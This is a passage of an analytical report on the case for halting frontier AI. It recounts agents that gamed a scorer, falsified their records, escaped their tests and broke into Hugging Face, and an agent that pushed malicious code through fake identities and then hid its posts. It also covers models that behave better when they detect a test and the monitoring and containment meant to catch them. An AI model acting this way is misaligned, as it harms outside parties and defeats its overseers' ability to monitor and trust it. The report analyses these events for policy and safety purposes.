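| Research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | Nearly all, including the choice of projects | Most engineering, with people choosing and checking |
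| Inventing a method the model has not seen | 15% of the human gain | Matches good human methods repeatedly | Still falls well short without human ideas |
| When the largest gains come | Partly with bigger training runs | Between bigger training runs as well | Mainly when companies add compute |

According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both dates pass while people still choose the projects and reject most of the agents' papers, the shortest forecasts will have been wrong about AI speeding up its own development. A speed-up that stays at a factor of 2 would be harder to interpret because, on Cotra's account, AI would have to help researchers more every year just to maintain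 that pace. Steady progress could therefore hide a growing dependence on AI.

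## Whether more capable systems would do catastrophic harm

Faster progress strengthens the case for a halt only if more capable systems would do serious harm. They could cause such harm through misuse or a loss of control, in which a system does damage that its operators do not want and cannot stop. Either would require several things to go wrong together, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

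### What has to go wrong

Misuse becomes catastrophic if an attacker wants to do enormous damage, AI gives that attacker real help, and the defences fail. A catastrophic loss of control requires a system that pursues harmful aims, the ability to act on them, and people who do not notice in time or cannot stop it. The probability of either chain is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

where *p*₁ is the probability of the first link, and *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of the later links if the earlier ones hold. With invented figures of 90, 50 and 2 per cent, *P* is 0.9 per cent. Making the first link certain would raise it only to 1 per cent, while raising the last from 2 to 4 per cent would double it. Most disagreement about the danger is therefore about the weakest link. The links also affect one another, since a more capable system can do more and is harder to oversee.

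| Route | Best-supported links | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for hacking | Attackers are plentiful and already use AI | Defences would have to fail in many places faster than people could repair them |
| Misuse for biological weapons | A few people have wanted to cause mass death | AI would have to help with laboratory work as well as with knowledge |
| Loss of control | Agents have attacked real systems while nobody was watching | The system would have to pursue lasting control, and not just the completion of a task |

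The last entry reflects what developers have seen so far. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its Mythos Preview model had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. A system that breaks rules to finish a job can still do great damage, but it has less reason to resist being switched off once the job is done.

### How much AI helps attackers and defenders

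*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an online wiki, describes one operator who used two AI services to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The entry compares this with a 2025 campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 targets. Operations of this size used to need a team, according to the entry, but neither case shows what the attackers would have achieved without AI.

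Counts of software flaws give a rough idea of the balance between attack and defence. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that attackers still exploited about 1.4 per cent of the recorded flaws. If the total doubles while that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from about 700 to about 1,400.

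Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone then repairs it. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 per cent were marked as fixed, though some repairs may be missing from the list. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws while they remained open.

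For biology, the most useful evidence comes from people doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks relevant to making viruses. Of those who could use AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Combining the five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

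The trial is good evidence that the models of summer 2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about experts, who need less help with hands-on lab work, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial could also have missed a moderate benefit because so few people finished.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence on loss of control comes from an attack that nobody ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route counted as failure. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off the filters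 that normally block hacking.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

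Many of the tasks were impossible, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one agent discovered that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

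Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have just submitted the flag, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read the records of their work, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive that scorer.

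Some agents thought data stored at Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of one system to having administrator-level access in several groups of computers. They ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code collections and obtained some private data.

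The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. At least 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified part of those records, though only in small tests. The agents also made mistakes, ignored one another's instructions and sometimes undid one another's work.

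Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of these agents did.

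The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the swarm probably shut them down, though apparently not in response to the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. It had missed several warnings. In May, agents in training had left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop the tests. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the software store. It repaired the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. Ten days later, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI connected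 the attack to its agents, and it made the connection public the next day.

### The harm, and what remains disputed

The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models or data the company hosts. The company had to rebuild computers and replace stolen credentials, and it reported the attack to the police. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

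The agents could have done more damage. One noticed that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to. Most were looking for information about a scoring program, which they could get without breaking anything. The small loss is therefore better evidence of the agents' goals than of their capabilities.

AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used it to pick out the intrusion from routine security alerts, then to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis, because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Such filters obstructed only the defender in this case, because OpenAI had turned them off for the attacking agents.

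OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, while the investigators think they mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls the attack an elaborate cover-up. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

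| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents interested in computers and credentials are the most relevant to loss of control, because such access is useful for almost any aim. These numbers are uncertain because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

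There is also disagreement over how unusual the attack was. OpenAI calls it an outlier, caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software OpenAI provides with its products. But even if the scale of the attack was a fluke, the habit behind it was not. OpenAI also found that during training the research model had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch, because doing so sometimes earned a reward.

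Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

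### Other laboratories' incidents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Because of that connection, Anthropic's models did not have to escape the test environment to reach those systems.

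The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, caused an incident of its own in late July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off the developers' filters to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

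In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public instructions that later agents found and followed, so the 9 runs were not independent. That makes 9 out of 43 a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this.

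The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs agents attacked even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think it needed to.

AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had believed its targets were real, and later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so the attacks probably did not come from ignorance that they were wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested.

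Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin said nobody was monitoring any of these tests properly. That is encouraging in one respect, since monitoring is much easier to improve than a model's aims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they take effect, and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests run inside its own containment software and found no case in which a model had broken out and reached outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none of these compromised outside systems.

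### What working together added

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents on the message board during the main attack took part in it. The transcripts suggest that agents copied their peers, but they cannot show what each would have done alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved by itself. For example, some agents ran experiments whose results they would never see, and others learned about the scorer only because of those experiments.

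Agents could also defer to the message board as an authority, and some that noticed something alarming reported it there instead of to a person. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

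A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss this behaviour, because it appears only when agents can find one another. To measure the group's effect, researchers would have to give isolated and connected agents the same impossible tasks and compare how many of each attacked outside systems.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could be able to take over the entire internet. It would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a worry and gave no probability for it.

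One assumption behind the warning is that hacking ability will grow fast enough. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow almost threefold in 6 months and eightfold in 12. Nobody knows whether that is enough. The July swarm got deep into the systems of only one outside company, helped by login details that people had left exposed. It also used someone's account at a second service and took over a customer's program at a third. Systems on the internet vary, and a flaw in one is often absent from another. But a botnet could do enormous damage without controlling anything close to the whole internet.

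The swarm would also have to survive discovery. In July the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack collapsed when most of them stopped. A persistent botnet would need either agents that could run on stolen hardware or simpler malicious programs that kept working after the agents had gone. Criminals have used such programs for decades. OpenAI saw a small sign of persistence on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found digital keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to part of its systems.

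Amodei's assumption about misalignment is harder to judge. In separate tests, AISI found that every model sometimes cheated on hacking exercises, and that more capable models had no clear tendency to cheat more or less. AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers train them. A more capable swarm could therefore easily be as misaligned as the July one, but developers who have learned from July could also make it less so. Agents that are trying only to pass a test have little reason to seize the internet, unless they conclude that controlling other computers would help them pass.

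A human attacker would remove that difficulty by supplying the aim. OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to use groups of agents deliberately, in attacks more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. Amodei's scenario is more plausible as misuse than as an accident, although an attacker would first need access to a capable enough model without its safeguards.

Finally, defenders would have to fail on a vast scale. The security specialists who dealt with the summer's attacks take the threat seriously. OpenAI warns that a swarm may find and exploit any single mistake in a company's defences, so companies need several independent layers. Hugging Face thinks defenders will have to use AI to keep up. AISI, however, still thinks ordinary good practice is the most effective response, and in its own incident a careful maintainer was enough to stop the malicious code. It also admits that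 in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A large and costly attack within Amodei's period seems quite possible. Control of the whole internet would require all four assumptions to hold at once, and the evidence for that is weak.

### How harm might grow with capability

The summer's incidents show that AI agents will sometimes attack real targets without anyone asking them to. They are much less useful for predicting how much worse attacks will get. Harm could rise gradually, with each better model breaking into a few more systems. It could also stay low for years while defences hold, then jump when a model can get past a kind of defence that most organisations share. Both patterns would look the same at first, and a handful of incidents from one summer, involving models of similar ability, are not enough to tell them apart.

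The incidents also don't reliably show how often such behaviour occurs. Laboratories looked hardest at tests that had already gone wrong, and most of these tests combined unusually hard tasks with missing safeguards. Even in the OpenAI tests, the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had started. The share may be far lower in ordinary use, but people run vastly more agents there, so rare behaviour could still occur often.

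A better experiment would put successive models in the same closed copy of a company's network, with the same instructions and the same defenders, and record how often each attacked and how far it got. Anthropic has tried part of this by giving Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 a simulated version of an earlier incident involving Mythos 5. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Each time a model took a harmful action, it had first stated that its surroundings were simulated. These models might behave better if they thought the targets were real. But a model that can recognise a simulation could also behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it, so a good result would be just as hard to interpret.

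## What it would take to demonstrate safety

If a model may behave well in a test only because it recognised the test, its developer will find it hard to prove that the model is safe. The developer would also need a definition of "safe". Bengio and colleagues want a halt until protections are adequate, and the signatories of the 2025 statement want one until scientists agree, but neither group has defined a threshold for safety.

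### Four possible standards

The choice of standard largely decides how long a halt would last.

| Standard | What the developer must show | When a halt would end |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | A catastrophe is impossible | Never, because no amount of testing can show this |
| Risk below a set number | For example, less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year | When someone can measure or calculate risks that small |
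| No more risk than existing tools | People could do no more harm with the model than they already can | Possibly within months |
| Compliance with a procedure | The developer ran the required tests and wrote the required documents | When the paperwork is complete |

If regulators judge each new model against existing tools, the level of risk they accept can rise over time. If a regulator ignores any increase in risk of 10 per cent or less, and each approved model becomes the baseline for the next, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten models, even though every model passed.

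A safety procedure can leave out the systems that matter most. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows Californian and European Union rules on the most capable models. It covers the models OpenAI has released, but internal models only in some cases, and only for risks from evading oversight. It might not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### How a safety case works

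Safety cases became common in industries where an accident can kill many people. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators in British waters be required to submit one for each platform. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes using them in both companies' own rules and government regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the standard as "acceptably safe" in a given context, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

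Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. They sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its user tried.
- **Control.** The model might be able to, but containment and monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could do it, but will behave as its developers intend.
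- **Deference.** Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge the model to be safe.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer rely on it as their models improve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For hacking, OpenAI now has to argue that it can control or trust such a model.

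To build a safety case, the developer states a claim, explains why it should be true and supplies evidence for each part of the explanation. A reviewer then looks for gaps. A short case about biological weapons might look like this.

| Part | Example | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model, as sold to the public, no more than doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus | Why only novices? Is doubling acceptable? |
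| Argument | Novices fail mainly at laboratory work, the model helps little with that, and filters block the most dangerous questions | Could an expert use it to fill one gap? Could a thief run it without the filters? |
| Evidence | A randomised laboratory trial, and attempts by specialists to get past the filters | Did the trial use this model? How long did the specialists try? |
| Review | Outside biologists and security specialists examine the unfiltered model | Who pays them, and can they stop the release? |

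The trial of 153 novices shows how hard even this claim is to prove. Its results were compatible with AI making success 2.62 times as likely, so the developer would have failed to show that the model no more than doubles the chance. If the central estimate stayed at 1.4 times, ruling out a doubling would take roughly 470 people, about three times as many. The results were also compatible with no effect, so a government that had to prove the model dangerous would have failed too, and the decision would have depended on who had the burden of proof.

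*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024), which British government researchers at AISI helped write, sets out a similar case for hacking. It shows how a developer could argue that a model gives attackers too little help to matter. The developer breaks the risk down into particular kinds of attack, chooses test tasks to represent them, and uses the model's failures on those tasks as evidence. A reviewer can then dispute one step, such as the difficulty of the tasks, without having to accept or reject the whole case.

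*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team has to reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research leader can then each veto the run. If someone later discovers a flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI should begin pausing every affected run. The dissent report is a good way to stop a team from persuading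 itself that a run is safe, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which has an interest in the model being trained.

### How far testing can go

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

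(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million trials, also without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 million. If people used the model a billion times a day, a rate of 1 in a million would still mean about a thousand failures every day.

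These numbers hold only if each trial is independent. A developer that runs 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each has 3 million results. But if the model nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer has in effect tested only about 3,000 cases, and can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

Real use must also resemble the tests. If one use in 1,000 is of a kind that the tests leave out, the model could fail in all of those uses, and so in 1 in 1,000 uses overall, however many tests it had passed. Attackers make this worse because they search for the rare request that makes the model fail instead of sampling at random.

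The method can fail completely if the model recognises tests. A model that misbehaves in 1 real use out of 100, but recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, will fail only 1 test in 10,000. A developer who runs 3,000 tests has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, when the true rate is 1 in 100. More tests would eventually reveal the problem, unless the model recognised every test.

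### Training, interpretability and audits

Developers cannot test every situation, so they need evidence that good behaviour in tests carries over to untested situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some evidence of this from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score, but it did no better in separate audits.

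Given that last result, a developer could produce an excellent test score without making its model any safer, so anyone reviewing a safety case would need audits that the developer had not trained for.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, since some kinds of training generalize much better than others. But nobody has a reliable way to predict which kinds will work, and a safety case for a new model needs one.

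Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help researchers evaluate models that recognise when they are being tested. Researchers can look for internal activity linked to the idea of being tested, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehaviour rose in some cases. A rise shows that earlier tests made the model look better behaved than it is. If misbehaviour doesn't rise, that is weaker evidence that the earlier tests were accurate, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity.

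Developers also read the reasoning that models write out before they act. This can catch models that openly discuss cheating, but Fortune (2026) reports research by Anthropic and others showing that the written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

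Outside auditors can check whether a developer has chosen its evidence selectively. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes work by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and the right to publish. Auditors can make the evidence more trustworthy, but they cannot tell whether a model will behave well outside its tests if nobody in the field knows how to.

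### Commitments that depend on capability

Most developers have dealt with this uncertainty by making "if-then" commitments, which Bengio and colleagues recommend. A company might promise, for example, to store a model's weights more securely once the model can help novices make biological weapons. Developers can then avoid expensive precautions for weak models and commit to a response before money is at stake.

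METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies' policies included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were too weak. The policies called for tests that draw out everything a model can do, usually during training, before release and after release. Companies could also change their policies as they learned more.

Commitments to add safeguards have held up better than commitments to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Conditional commitments should work this way, taking effect before danger is proven. Anthropic had also promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping while others continued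 would not make the world safer.

In August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, at which its framework had pledged the company to pause. It paused some work but also announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. There were good reasons to revise the document, since much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. But the pledge did not bind OpenAI very firmly if the company could rewrite it on reaching the threshold.

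### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked each job before letting it restart. On 7 August it reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while the company studied smaller runs.

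OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research so that breaching one would not be enough to reach the internet. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the jobs it considered riskiest, but now required it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use.

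Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, though its models had broken into real systems during tests.

The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, half the time OpenAI's August target allowed, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The fast detection did little good because the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for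 another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a company statement saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to need further pauses as AI developed. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run with improved alignment training.

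Work on other models restarted on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. This testing is much better evidence than a list of precautions, because OpenAI was looking for its own mistakes, but it cannot show that a later, more capable model would find no other weaknesses.

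By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

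OpenAI itself judged these changes sufficient. Its August account names no outside body that had to agree, and in September the company set the conditions for resuming and checked its own fixes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, objects that after the Hugging Face attack, employees decided how quickly to resume work on the same models with only partial repairs made. It argues that OpenAI's non-profit parent must be accountable for such decisions, because state attorneys general secured safety commitments when they allowed the company to restructure. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of assessing catastrophic risks among existing teams, but OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the original team.

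The pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for a week or two and survive. They are less useful as a model for a government halt, because OpenAI never published a standard that outsiders could have used to judge whether it was restarting too soon.

### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants

Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this in the air would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour once in a billion hours.

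AI developers would like to use the same reasoning. OpenAI relies on alignment, containment and monitoring. If each failed once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, all three would fail together once in a billion times. But a model attempting to escape would try to defeat the containment and mislead the monitor at the same time. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one cause will defeat all three safeguards, the risk of all three failing is at least 1 per cent, however good each is separately. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and similar models could easily share a weakness.

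Aviation regulators require strict methods of writing and checking software, and do not usually ask for its probability of failure. Even aviation therefore relies on procedure for the part of an aircraft that most resembles AI. However, engineers can trace each requirement for a flight program to particular lines of code, which they cannot do with the billions of parameters in an AI model.

Regulators approve medicines before ruling out rare side effects. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take a drug intended for long-term use before it is approved. If none of them has a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule shows only that the side effect probably affects fewer than 1 person in 500. Regulators accept this uncertainty because they weigh the risk against the benefit, doctors report problems later and the manufacturer can withdraw the drug. This is a sensible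 model for AI systems whose mistakes people can correct, but a poor one for systems that could permanently escape control.

Nuclear disasters are rare and can't be tested directly, so engineers again calculate the risk from the reliability of a reactor's parts. The American target is less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had at least five major meltdowns, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of these reactors did not have to meet the American target, so the comparison is rough. But three of the meltdowns happened at Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami knocked out most of the backup power, which shows that even a mature industry can badly underestimate the chance that its safeguards will fail together.

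### If nobody can meet the standard

Opponents of a halt can reasonably object that requiring proof of safety amounts to a permanent ban if nobody can ever prove a very capable model safe. Supporters reply that, in that case, nobody should build one.

The objection succeeds against a standard of zero risk, which no aircraft or medicine could meet, but it is much weaker against a limit such as 1 in 1,000. If a developer cannot show that the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is below even that limit, the lack of proof is a good reason to wait. This argument for waiting works less well for models whose mistakes people could correct, and developers can already make a fair case that some less capable models lack dangerous abilities.

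Supporters of a halt would still have to define the safety standard that a model must meet. Governments could ask for evidence that developers might be able to produce within a few years. For example, outside teams could spend a fixed time trying to break a model's containment, and researchers could publish predictions of how the model would behave in situations its training didn't cover, which auditors would then test. Passing would not prove that the model was safe, but it would be stronger evidence than a company's own assurance.

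OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise as companies prove their safeguards also lacks a standard, because it specifies neither the first limit nor what a developer would have to do to pass a safety check. The company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity may help to decide when a check is due, but it does not measure whether the model is safe.

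## What powers governments have to stop an AI system

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and restart, because no American law set conditions for either. Congress has never passed a law designed to halt AI systems. But in June 2026, the US government cut off every customer's access to two of Anthropic's models in less than a day.

### What Washington can do now

Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The review is voluntary, but companies may have little choice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

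The Commerce Department's AI safety centre is supposed to be independent. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press learned in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House can influence the people who judge models, a company that has fallen out of favour may find it harder to get a model approved.

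The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, gives the government no new powers. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack outside systems.
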